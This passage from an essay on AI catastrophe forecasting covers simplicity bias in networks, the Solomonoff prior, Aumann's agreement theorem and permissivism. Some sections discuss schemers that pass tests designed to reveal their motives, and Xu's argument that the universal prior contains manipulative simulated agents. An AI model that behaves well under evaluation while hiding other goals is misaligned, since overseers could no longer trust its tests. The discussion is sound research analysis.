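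Even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but there were so many complex functions that together they still accounted for most of the total probability. The researchers found similar patterns in networks trained to classify images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, though these were too large for the full calculation.

In the argument about overfitting, these results support both Belrose and Pope's claim that training does not choose evenly among the functions that fit the training data and their critics' claim that a count of parameter settings can explain why networks generalise.

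### Is this bias the universal prior?

Mingard and colleagues treat Lempel–Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, and suggest that the theory of Solomonoff's method might help explain why networks work. Sterkenburg, in his 2026 chapter, finds the measured bias towards simplicity interesting but sees little use, or even meaning, in calling it a proxy for the universal prior. The experiments show that certain networks have a prior resembling the one associated with a popular compression method. Every computable predictor favours data that have short descriptions in some code, so a bias towards one kind of simplicity does not bring a network closer to Solomonoff's ideal. Because the network is computable, it also cannot share that ideal's reliability.

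The two measures can also differ greatly. Lempel–Ziv compression barely shortens the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. For a string of only 128 bits, Kolmogorov complexity can depend heavily on the reference machine.

Sterkenburg's objection does not undermine the measurements. Lempel–Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, so the experiment might not have found a bias towards low complexity. Carlsmith similarly finds experiments with an independent measure more informative than a theorem linking probability to short descriptions. He suspects that such a theorem is close to trivial, because one can always design a code that gives likely functions short descriptions. Sterkenburg recommends treating the bias as a particular assumption about the data and asking when it holds.

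### From small networks to goals

The experiments with Boolean functions do not show whether the bias favours schemers. A schemer and an honest system may give the same answers throughout training and differ only in other situations. A bias of this kind would favour whichever behaves more simply across all situations. Belrose and Pope would expect this to be the honest system, because it doesn't have to switch behaviour. Hubinger argues that the schemer's goal can be simpler, which would favour the schemer, but a simple goal can produce complicated behaviour. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that arise during training, beyond the one they measured at the start.

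A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues that bears more directly on goals. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, a goal nobody had intended. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The agent was far too limited to scheme, so the experiment is better evidence about how goals generalise than about Carlsmith's 25%.

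Good behaviour may be weak evidence that a more capable system is honest. Suppose Ada has a 25% credence that a particular system is a schemer, and it passes a test that honest systems always pass. If schemers would pass 90% of the time, her credence falls only to 23%. If they would pass 10% of the time, it falls to 3%. Carlsmith expects schemers to behave well on tests designed to reveal their motives, so a good result leaves her near her prior. Research that reveals how a network works inside might better distinguish schemers from honest systems.

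Experiments have largely replaced arguments from priors about overfitting, because anyone can test a network on new examples. Researchers have made less experimental progress on schemers. Experiments on training can narrow the range of reasonable priors, but forecasters still have to judge whether a bias found in small networks carries over to the goals of much larger ones.

### The claim that the universal prior is malign

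Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the universal prior itself contains schemers. The prior penalises a program for its length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate an entire universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes to specify. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify both a universe in which intelligent life develops and a rule for reading part of that universe as the program's output.

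Beings in such a universe might work out that this output affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. They could simulate our universe and output our observations accurately until we faced an important decision, then output whatever would lead us to act as they wished.

To have much influence, their program must compete with one that simulates our universe directly. The direct program also needs bits to pick out the right record from everything in that universe. Xu argues that the simulated beings can use fewer bits for this by concentrating on important decisions and on reference machines that give their own universe a short description. His rough figures imply a billionfold to trillionfold advantage (30 to 40 bits), but he says he is unsure of the largest factor.

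One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to manipulate must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the program does not need an instruction to switch, because the beings it simulates would make that choice themselves. A second objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that one especially simple universe might outweigh the rest, or that few beings might care about any given decision. A third objection is that simulating other universes might take too much computation, and Xu concedes that this depends on how much computing power the beings have.

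Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not rule out this kind of manipulation, because a few false predictions at decisive moments could fit within its limit on total error.

The argument has little bearing on AI systems that people can build. Belrose and Pope point out that nobody can run Solomonoff's method and that neural networks look nothing like it, and Carlsmith doubts that arguments about unlimited searches over programs deserve much weight. A real network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer, too little to simulate a universe. Even a modest penalty for running time would change the theoretical prior too. If each doubling of running time added a one-bit penalty, a program that took 2^100 times as long as another would have a penalty 100 bits larger.

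The argument matters more for the proposal to treat the universal prior as the correct starting point for forecasts. If Xu is right, then even if Ada and Ben agreed on a reference machine and could somehow compute the exact probability of an AI catastrophe, the number might partly reflect what simulated beings wanted them to believe. They would have a reason to reject it unrelated to the choice of machine.

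## Why people with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree

Suppose Ada and Ben started from the same prior, whatever its source, and differ only because they have since learned different things. They could reach agreement by pooling all their evidence, as Scott and Fred did with the urn. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that their credences must be equal once they are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This holds even if neither person has revealed any evidence.

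### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people have the same credence in a proposition if three conditions hold. First, they have a common prior, which covers every way the world might be, including what each of them might learn. Second, each has reached their present credence by conditionalizing that prior on private information. Third, their credences are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

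The proof is a counting argument. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ada's credence in catastrophe is 20% and Ben's is 1%. Suppose also that their common knowledge leaves open 1,000 possibilities, all equally likely under the common prior. Ada's private information divides these possibilities into groups, and she knows which group contains the true one. Her credence must be 20% in every group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is 20%. So catastrophe happens in a fifth of each group, and therefore in 200 of the 1,000 possibilities. Ben's information divides the same 1,000 into different groups, and his credence must be 1% in each, so catastrophe happens in 10 of the 1,000. These counts contradict each other, so people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of these two credences.

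If Ada and Ben had different priors, they would weight the 1,000 possibilities differently and could knowingly disagree, with Ada at 20% and Ben at 1%. The same steps then show that Ada's 20% is the probability of catastrophe under her prior given only their common knowledge, and Ben's 1% is the probability under his. Their private information averages out, so the whole gap comes from their priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* likewise rejects the claim that anything can happen when people have different priors.

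### A conversation about nine cards

The theorem requires more than two people knowing each other's probabilities. For example, someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Ada and Ben want the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Ada can tell only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Each knows which groups of cards the other can tell apart. The card drawn is the 1.

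Ada and Ben take turns announcing their credences. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies this procedure in general. Ada has three possible cards, and one counts, so she says 1/3. Ben has four, and two count, so he says 1/2.

| Announcement | Cards it rules out | Cards left for someone who only listens |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
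| Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Ada: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | None | 1–3 |

Ada and Ben knew each other's credences before either spoke. Ada knew that the card was in 1–3, so she knew that Ben had four possible cards and a credence of 1/2. Ben knew that her credence would be 1/3 whether the card was in 1–3 or was the 4. Yet they disagreed, because he could not be sure that she knew his credence. If the card had been the 4, she would have known only that it was in 4–6, and his credence could have been 1/2 or 0. In that case, she would have learned from his 1/2 that the card was the 4, and she would have said 1. When she repeated 1/3 instead, he could rule out the 4, which he could not do after her first 1/3.

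Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such a dialogue always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are finitely many possibilities. They also showed that reaching agreement can take any number of steps, with both people repeating the same conflicting numbers until the last step.

The number they agree on may also differ from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. If Ada sees one fair coin and Ben sees another, and the question is whether the coins match, each will keep saying 50%, even though together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. People with different information will nearly always have slightly different credences, so an exact credence usually identifies the information behind it.

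Forecasters of AI catastrophe give round numbers, which reveal much less about their evidence than exact probabilities would. Even an exact probability can be ambiguous, as Aumann shows with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, someone who has seen one head in one toss will give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so will someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who does not know how many tosses the 2/3 is based on cannot tell how far to revise their own estimate. By the theorem, the two people would still reach the same estimate if they kept exchanging estimates, but they would get there faster by describing their evidence.

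### How much talk agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows. Aaronson had earlier conjectured that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people disagree.

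The proof uses the average square of a person's credence over all possible outcomes. Before seeing a fair coin land, a person gives heads 50%, so the average square is 0.25. After seeing it, they give heads 100% half the time and 0% the other half, so the average square rises to 0.5. As long as two people have at least a δ chance of being more than ε apart, each message leaves the listener with an average square more than δε² above the speaker's. The average can never exceed 1, so after at most 1/(δε²) messages, the chance that they are more than ε apart falls below δ.

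These messages state exact credences. Aaronson shows that rough two-bit messages also work, though the limit on their number in his proof is about 3,000 times higher, a factor he did not try to reduce. The distance ε is in percentage points, so forecasts of 10% and 1% are within 10 points of each other although they are 3.5 bits apart. Coming within half a point with 90% probability takes at most 400,000 exact messages.

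These probabilities come from the common prior, so the result describes what Ada and Ben should expect when they start to talk. The long stalemates that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed are possible, but Ada and Ben must consider them unlikely in advance. By Aaronson's limit, they should have put the chance of staying at least 19 points apart throughout 1,000 messages at less than 3%.

The two people can agree and still be wrong, as the two coins show. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement brings both people close to the answer they would get by pooling all their information. Roughly, each person's information must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The coins violate this condition, because one coin is uninformative alone but settles the answer once the other is known. Agreeing on what to do can also take longer than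 agreeing on a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that people who tell each other which action they expect to be best may exchange arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that need little communication.

Real arguments do not go the way these theorems describe. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice gives them 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90% after she tells him hers. He will then know everything her number reveals as well as what he knew before, and she cannot expect a better-informed estimate from the same prior to be higher or lower than hers on average. Likewise, after Ada says 20%, she should expect Ben's next number to average 20%. If she expects him to move only from 1% to 3%, she does not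 regard him as a Bayesian who shares her prior.

### Must rational people share a prior?

According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But he thought they might be attributing systematic biases to each other, which would explain the disagreement without different priors.

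Savage's theory derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her choices. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. The economist Robin Hanson replies in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that probabilities and utilities mean different things. Calling an event unlikely doesn't mean caring little about what happens in it, so people could be free to hold any utilities without being free to hold any probabilities. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that probabilities might have stricter rules than utilities, not what those rules are.

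Another economist, Faruk Gul, questioned whether the prior exists. Ada and Ben never knew nothing while holding a prior over everything they might learn. A theorist can construct such a prior from their present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other, but it need not describe anything they ever believed. In his 1998 reply, Aumann maintained that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, and he treated the common prior as an idealisation to be judged by its usefulness.

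Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that most people already apply the common prior assumption to one person at different times. Someone who should update by conditionalization should have the same prior on Tuesday as on Monday. If two people may have different priors, why not one person on different days? Dutch book arguments suggest an answer, because they count against inconsistency within one person but not against differences between two. A couple with a joint bank account would have a reason to adopt the same odds, but two independent forecasters would not.

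### Where a prior came from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues for common priors in a different way, without first assuming that they are rational. He considers what people should believe about how they got their priors. Suppose that before Ada and Ben were born, a coin toss gave her the prior that puts catastrophe at 20% and him the one that puts it at 1%. Had the coin landed the other way, each would have had the other's prior.

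Hanson asks what Ada should have believed before the toss, if she could have held beliefs then. He calls these beliefs her pre-prior, and requires her actual prior to equal her pre-prior updated on the result of the toss. Her pre-prior must therefore give catastrophe a 20% chance if she gets the high prior and 1% if she gets the low one. But a coin toss before her birth has no connection with whether AI will be dangerous. If she accepts this, the two chances must be equal, which contradicts the requirement. So if she accepts that an unrelated coin toss determined her prior, and she satisfies Hanson's condition, her prior cannot differ from Ben's.

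Genes and upbringing raise the same difficulty. Hanson's example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them inherited a gene for favouring small universes, she has no reason to think that people are more likely to inherit this gene when the universe is small. To keep different priors, the astronomers would also have to disagree about where their priors came from, each believing that only their own came from a process that tracks the size of the universe.

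Hanson's condition rules out some judgments that seem sensible. For example, Ada may think that if she had grown up in the sixteenth century, her prior would have made witchcraft likely and she would have been wrong. This violates the condition, which requires her pre-prior to make witchcraft likely in the case where she receives that prior. She can reply that a prior from a bad source deserves no weight. This works for witchcraft if she has reasons to trust a modern education over a sixteenth-century one, but it helps her against Ben only if she also has a reason to trust the source of her prior over the source of his.

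Aaronson rejects the common prior for another reason. He notes that nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience requires people to have one, and suggests that a person's prior is part of what makes her who she is. Alice can work out what she would expect if she had Bob's prior without wanting to adopt that expectation. Aaronson does not conclude that every prior is rational. But a forecaster wants her prior to be accurate, and the fact that it is hers gives her no reason to think it is. Hanson's argument seems stronger on this point, though it does not identify the prior that Ada and Ben should share, and would allow them both to settle on 20%, 1% or something else.

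### Are disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest if the two people respect each other's abilities and each states their best estimate of the truth. They conclude that most disagreements are not honest in this sense. They accuse people of breaking a standard they apply to others, not of lying, since most people believe most of what they say in an argument.

Cowen and Hanson observe that people disagree about far more topics than their genes could encode opinions on, but argue that a single inherited tendency could produce all these disagreements. If each person believes, without much evidence, that she reasons better than others, any chance influence on her first opinion will persist when she meets someone who disagrees. In a survey they cite, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise such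 self-flattery in others, so by their own standards they should not rely on it. When they do, Cowen and Hanson say, they are deceiving themselves or seeking something other than the truth, such as confidence or a reputation for originality.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people avoid this fault. If one person in 10,000 avoided it, and two billion people each had 100 long conversations with randomly chosen people, about 1,000 pairs should have discovered that they no longer disagree in this way. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart perhaps from cults and fans, and infer that honest truth-seekers are extremely rare.

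This calculation is crude, as they admit, and it is weak evidence, because nobody keeps track of who agrees and 1,000 pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss. Their stronger evidence is that academics who know the theorem go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson take this as a sign that such academics do not put truth first, but some of them may reject the common prior, as Aaronson does. Someone can also condemn a sociologist's inflated view of himself without accepting that every difference in priors is vanity. The sceptical forecasters, for example, do not flatter themselves by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

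Aumann's suggestion that people suspect each other of bias does not fully answer Cowen and Hanson either. Who is more biased is itself a question of fact, so people with a common prior should come to agree on it too. If Ada and Ben each remain certain that the other is the biased one, that disagreement also needs an explanation.

### People who cannot compute everything

Cowen and Hanson describe a related result, which Hanson published in 2003, for people who, like Ada and Ben, cannot calculate everything that follows from what they know. It applies to "Bayesian wannabes", who want their estimates to be as close as possible to those of a perfect Bayesian. If two wannabes make a few simple checks on their estimates and still agree to disagree about some fact, they must also agree to disagree about something that is the same in every possible state of the world, such as the digits of π or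 the average size of a person's errors across all states.

Private information about the world is irrelevant to such a question, so Ada cannot attribute their disagreement entirely to test results that Ben has not seen. Ultimately, they must disagree about a calculation or about who is better at calculating. Cowen and Hanson add that if Ada does not know whether her way of thinking about a problem is better than Ben's, she should want to average over both.

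Hanson's result does not show that limited reasoners will always agree. Two people may have done different parts of a long calculation and expect different answers. But the result does give them a reason to compare their working as well as their evidence.

Aaronson shows that limited reasoners could in principle imitate the Bayesian dialogue so well that nobody could tell them from perfect Bayesians. The method uses random sampling, and the computation it needs does not grow with the amount each person knows. But it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion if Ada and Ben want to come within 10 points with 90% probability. Aaronson says the procedure is not practical. A shortage of computation therefore remains a fairly good excuse for disagreement between people with a common prior, though a shortage of conversation is a poor one.

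### Could the universal prior be the common prior?

If people ought to share a prior, the universal prior is an obvious candidate because it does not depend on anyone's genes or upbringing. Aaronson considers a version proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He objects that it depends on the choice of programming language, that our experiences seem far more complex than a prior favouring short programs would lead us to expect, and that it is unclear why the prior should ignore how long a program runs.

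The universal prior can meet Aumann's first condition only if Ada and Ben use the same reference machine and the same description of the world, which must cover what each of them might observe. If their machines differ, they should expect their opinions to merge eventually, but until then they can knowingly disagree because their priors differ.

Hanson's argument also applies to the choice of machine. If Ada favours one machine only because she grew up with its concepts, and she could just as easily have grown up with Ben's, she has no reason to think that her machine is a better guide to the truth. Averaging over all the machines she could have had would require weights, and Müller's search for natural weights failed. Even if Ada and Ben agreed on a machine, they could not compute the prior, so at best they would be Bayesian wannabes with a common ideal.

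### What a persistent gap reveals

Suppose Ada and Ben tell each other their estimates, 20% and 1%, and talk for a year without either changing their estimate. They mean the same event by "catastrophe". If they had a common prior, updated it by conditionalization and had common knowledge of both estimates, they could not still disagree, so at least one of these conditions fails.

Slight doubts about each other's honesty are unlikely to explain Ada and Ben's gap of 19 percentage points. Cowen and Hanson point out that if two people each give only a small chance to having misheard or misled each other, any gap between their estimates must be correspondingly small. Ada and Ben could test whether they are updating properly by writing down, before each exchange, what they expect the other's next estimate to be. If Ada can reliably predict that Ben's estimate will stay far below hers, either he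 is not taking in the information in her estimate or they do not share a prior.

If they pass every such test and the gap remains, they have different priors. Ada can no longer attribute Ben's 1% to his not having seen her evidence, because private evidence no longer affects the comparison. The 4.6 bits between their forecasts are the difference between their priors after each is updated on what both openly know. Aumann's theorem does not require either of them to change their forecast. Ada considers Ben as able a forecaster as she is, and whether that should lead her to change her forecast anyway depends on whether the same evidence can support both numbers.

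## Whether the same evidence can support more than one rational credence

Suppose Ada and Ben have the same evidence about AI, mean the same event by "catastrophe" and can find no mistake in each other's reasoning, but have different credences that it will happen. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence in a claim. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has the wrong credence. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational credence. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count over 80 papers on the dispute since the philosopher Roger White attacked permissivism in 2005.

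### How much freedom, and for whom

A mild permissivist might say that the evidence about AI allows any credence in catastrophe from 5% to 10%, a range of about one bit. A strong permissivist might allow both 1% and 99%. Ada's 20% and Ben's 1% are 4.6 bits apart, so at least one of them could be irrational even if permissivism is true. Many permissivists also accept that some evidence allows only one credence. For example, if you know only that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be 50%.

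Some permissivists hold only that two people may rationally respond differently to the same evidence, while others hold that one person may also choose between responses. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, report that the philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks White's arguments succeed, at best, against the claim that one person may choose. But it may be hard to reject that claim while accepting that two people may differ. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* argues that the gap between the two positions is marginal, and that cases of reasonable disagreement between two people can be converted into cases where one person has a choice. If Ada grants that Ben's 1% is rational on evidence she also has, she needs some reason why she could not rationally switch to it.

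The everyday case for permissivism is that careful people who study the same evidence often disagree. Gideon Rosen gives the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has replied that people rarely share all their evidence, since even jurors who hear the same testimony have different past experiences. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that palaeontologists can easily share. She adds that if a lifetime of small experiences counted as relevant evidence, we could hardly say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. Her answer is less convincing for AI, because a forecaster may rely on unpublished test results or years of working with the systems, which are harder to share.

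Schoenfield also asks what could make a single credence correct. Uniqueness implies that your evidence supports one exact credence in the claim that more than 300 elephants exist, but no known principle of reasoning picks out that number, and Carnap's attempt to find such principles failed. Forrester (2023) argues in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that permissivists have a similar problem, because they cannot explain why a case is permissive or how permissive it is. For example, they would have to explain why credences from 5% to 10% are allowed but 11% is not.

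### White's pills

White imagines someone whose evidence permits her either to believe or to disbelieve a claim. She can study the evidence and reach her own conclusion, or she can randomly take one of two pills, one that would make her believe the claim and one that would make her disbelieve it. Either way she ends up with a rational belief, so a permissivist seems committed to saying that both methods are equally good ways of finding the truth, even though studying the evidence is obviously better.

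Schoenfield denies that equally rational beliefs must be equally likely to be true. On her view, people have epistemic standards, which are ways of weighing evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. A Bayesian's standards are her priors. A pill that changed Ada's belief but not her standards might leave her with a belief that her standards count against. A pill that also changed her standards would replace them with standards she trusts less. She therefore has a reason to refuse both pills, even if she would be rational after taking either.

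White could ask why Ada trusts her own standards if others are just as rational. Schoenfield admits that Ada has no independent reason to trust them, but says that defenders of uniqueness have no independent reason to think their own standards are the uniquely rational ones either. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's reply does not remove the arbitrariness, though he thinks a different appeal to standards can. Schoenfield's reply does show that Ada can consistently prefer her 20% to Ben's 1% without calling him irrational, but it gives no one else a reason to prefer her estimate.

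The same reply applies to Hanson's worry about where priors come from. Schoenfield considers a woman who believes in God and learns that she would have become an atheist, on the same evidence, if she had grown up elsewhere. In a comparison case, a student solves a logic problem and then learns that his teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug that ruins reasoning in his coffee. The student should clearly lose confidence. One explanation is that his belief may well be irrational, and another is that it may well be false.

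Schoenfield argues that only the possibility that a belief is irrational should count as a reason to lose confidence in it. The student has that reason, but the believer doesn't if both communities would have taught her rational standards. If the possibility of falsehood were enough, people would have to lose confidence in every permissive case, even where nothing odd had influenced them, so permissivists have to reject that rule. This part of her argument assumes permissivism. Someone still undecided about it may side with Hanson, because a forecaster wants to avoid false beliefs as well as irrational ones.

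### The gift of rationality

Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines a clinic that offers to make your little brother perfectly rational without changing his evidence. This sounds like a good present, but it might not be if permissivism were true.

If uniqueness is true, the treatment gives your brother the one credence that a rational person with his evidence would expect to be most accurate. If rationality requires only coherence, the treatment makes him coherent, and he will then expect his own credences to be more accurate than any others. Horowitz thinks that mild permissivists have no comparable answer. Suppose the rational range for some claim is 60% to 80%, your credence is 80%, and your brother's is 81%. The treatment might move him to 70%. You would expect this to make him less accurate, because by your credence his expected Brier penalty is 0.1601 at 81% and 0.17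 at 70%.

Pettigrew (2021), in *How permissive is rationality?*, replies that 81% has a fault that 70% lacks. Everyone whose credence is between 60% and 80% expects 80% to score better than 81%. They cannot all agree that some other credence would score better than one inside the range, because the person who holds that one expects it to score best. Pettigrew admits that this leaves open why the opinions of people in the range should matter, but defenders of uniqueness face the same question about the one credence they call rational.

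### Gaining truth and avoiding error

The philosopher William James observed that we want to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims conflict because someone who believes things more readily will tend to accept more truths but also make more errors. Kelly suggests that people may reasonably weigh the two aims differently, and that this could make different responses to the same evidence rational.

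The suggestion works for plain belief. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a true belief is worth 1 point and suspending judgement is worth 0. Someone who counts a false belief as −3 points should believe the claim, because she expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from believing it. Someone who counts a false belief as −9 points should suspend judgement, because he expects 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point from believing it.

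Kelly extends this to credences with an example of two people who have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about gaining truth gives the Democrat a 70% chance of winning, and the one who cares more about avoiding error gives 60%. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, argues that the extension fails. The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise errors differently, but under both, the best credence is the one that a person's evidence supports, so a different attitude to error doesn't change it. Some other scores favour a different credence. For example, if the penalty were the distance from the truth, a person at 20% would do best by reporting 0%. But a person who accepted that score would expect a credence other than her own to be more accurate, which seems irrational.

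The argument about plain belief also assumes that the evidence makes the claim 80% likely for both people. It shows that they may respond differently to the same probability, but Ada and Ben disagree about the probability itself.

Pettigrew tries to rescue James's idea by applying it to the choice of a prior. Before seeing any evidence, a person compares how accurate each possible prior would be in the best case and in the worst case. She gives the best case a weight of λ and the worst case a weight of 1 − λ. If λ is at most 1/2, she should give a claim and its negation 50% each. If λ is larger, she should give the claim a probability of either λ or 1 − λ. Someone with λ = 0.8 could therefore have a prior of 20%, and someone with λ = 0.99 could have a prior of 1%. If weights above 0.9 were irrational, the 20% prior would be permissible but the 1% prior would not.

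This produces a mild but strange permissivism. The person with λ = 0.8 could just as rationally start at 80% as at 20%, and the rule doesn't connect either number with how dangerous AI is. The cautious answer of 50% also depends on dividing the possibilities into two, which is the problem the cube factory raised for the principle of indifference.

### Trust in other people's reports

Dogramaci and Horowitz ask what purpose it serves for people to criticise each other's beliefs as irrational. The purpose can't be only to encourage consistency, because we also criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are perfectly consistent. It also can't be only to encourage reliable methods, because most of us would call a man irrational for trusting his hunches even if, unknown to him, they came from reliable clairvoyance.

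Their explanation is that the practice makes testimony safe to trust. If all rational people respond to evidence in the same way, a rational colleague's conclusion is the one you would have reached from her evidence. People can then divide up the work of gathering evidence and reasoning about it, without repeating each other's work or checking everyone's record. If permissivism is true, a rational colleague might have weighed the evidence in a way you don't trust, so her rationality is less useful to you. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, make a similar argument from deference. They add that we use judgements of rationality to plan what to believe in various situations, and that permissivism conflicts with this use too.

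A permissivist could trust only people who share her standards and still call some others rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that she would then have to track rationality and trustworthiness separately, and that it would be unclear why she should care whether people she does not trust are rational. Another objection is that approximate agreement would be nearly as useful as exact agreement and much easier to achieve. They answer that a range of credences is no easier to identify or enforce than a single credence, and that a high standard can be worth having even if few people meet it, as when a teacher marks essays strictly.

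Dogramaci and Horowitz's argument shows that shared standards are useful, but not that the evidence supports only one set of them. Similarly, it is useful for everyone in a country to drive on the same side of the road, but either side will do. They can answer that rational standards must also be reliable, which rules out many candidates. But two sets of standards could be equally reliable on all the questions people have been able to check and still lead to probabilities of 20% and 1% for AI catastrophe.

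### Where the two priors stand

Pure subjectivism is an extreme form of permissivism. It implies that, given a suitable prior, any credence in catastrophe strictly between 0 and 100% can be rational on the same evidence.

Under the universal prior, the evidence supports exactly one credence if everyone has to use the same reference machine, the same record of observations and the same way of encoding it, although nobody can compute that credence. In their exchange with Schoenfield, Horowitz and Dogramaci defend the possibility that rationality requires a credence nobody can identify. Schoenfield argues that people's opinions on some questions, such as whether it will rain in Honolulu exactly 100 years from now, are too vague for them to expect one exact credence to be the most accurate. She concludes that if "rational" is a word for the credences we expect to be accurate, we should call several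 credences on such a question rational.

Horowitz and Dogramaci reply that they don't know which credence is rational, like students in an exam who know a question has one right answer but can't work it out in time. They also think Schoenfield's use of the word "rational" is unstable. Someone whose opinion about the weather is a range from 40% to 70% could settle on 60% just for fun. She would then expect 60% to be the most accurate credence and would have to stop calling the others rational, although she had learned nothing new.

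A fixed reference machine would supply the right answer that Horowitz and Dogramaci believe in. But someone would still have to explain why that machine's answer should be more accurate than another's, and attempts to single out a natural machine have failed.

If people may choose their machines, the universal prior also permits more than one rational credence, and the range depends on which machines count as reasonable. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% under one reasonable machine, and another machine counts as reasonable if its log-odds for catastrophe are within a certain number of bits of the first machine's.

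| Largest difference allowed | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 5.3% | 18% |
| 3 bits | 1.4% | 47% |
| 8 bits | 0.04% | 97% |

Ada's and Ben's forecasts would both be permissible if the limit were 3.5 bits or more. If every universal machine counted, including the rigged ones, permissible forecasts would range from almost 0 to almost 1. Forrester's demand is hard to meet here because Solomonoff's theory doesn't explain why the limit should be 3 bits rather than 8.

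The February 2026 post on unprecedented catastrophes claims that reasonable scientific frameworks disagree about AI catastrophe, but it too leaves unexplained which frameworks count as reasonable. If each reasonable framework makes its own forecast rational, the claim amounts to permissivism about AI catastrophe. How much disagreement it permits depends on which frameworks are excluded as unreasonable.

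Schoenfield suspects that the dispute between permissivists and their opponents is largely about words. She compares it to asking whether there is more than one way to shoot an arrow well, a question that someone writing a manual and someone judging a competition may answer differently. But whether or not Ada calls Ben's forecast rational, she still has to decide what to do about it.

### What Ada should do on meeting Ben

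The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less confident and take the two answers about equally seriously. Adam Elga's equal-weight view generalises this. If you would have thought, before learning an equally able person's conclusion, that you were both equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you should still think so once you disagree.

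Kelly, in *Online Papers*, reports Christensen's view that a principle called Independence divides people who accept this kind of advice from people who reject it. On this principle, Ada must judge Ben's reliability without using the reasoning they disagree about. She may not argue that Ben must be a poor forecaster because he says 1% when the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts after people discover that they disagree. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, and Ben has assessed it correctly but Ada has made a mistake. If both move to the middle, Ben gives up a correct assessment because of Ada's error. Or suppose both have misjudged the evidence. It would be odd if averaging their opinions were enough to make them reasonable. On Kelly's view, the rational credence depends on both the original evidence and the fact that an able person disagrees.

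Kelly's rule is hard to apply in practice because Ada and Ben will each think that the original evidence favours their own forecast. Kelly can answer that a rule may be correct even if people often misapply it. Defenders of equal weight can reply that Ada needs advice she can follow when she doesn't know whether she or Ben has made the mistake.

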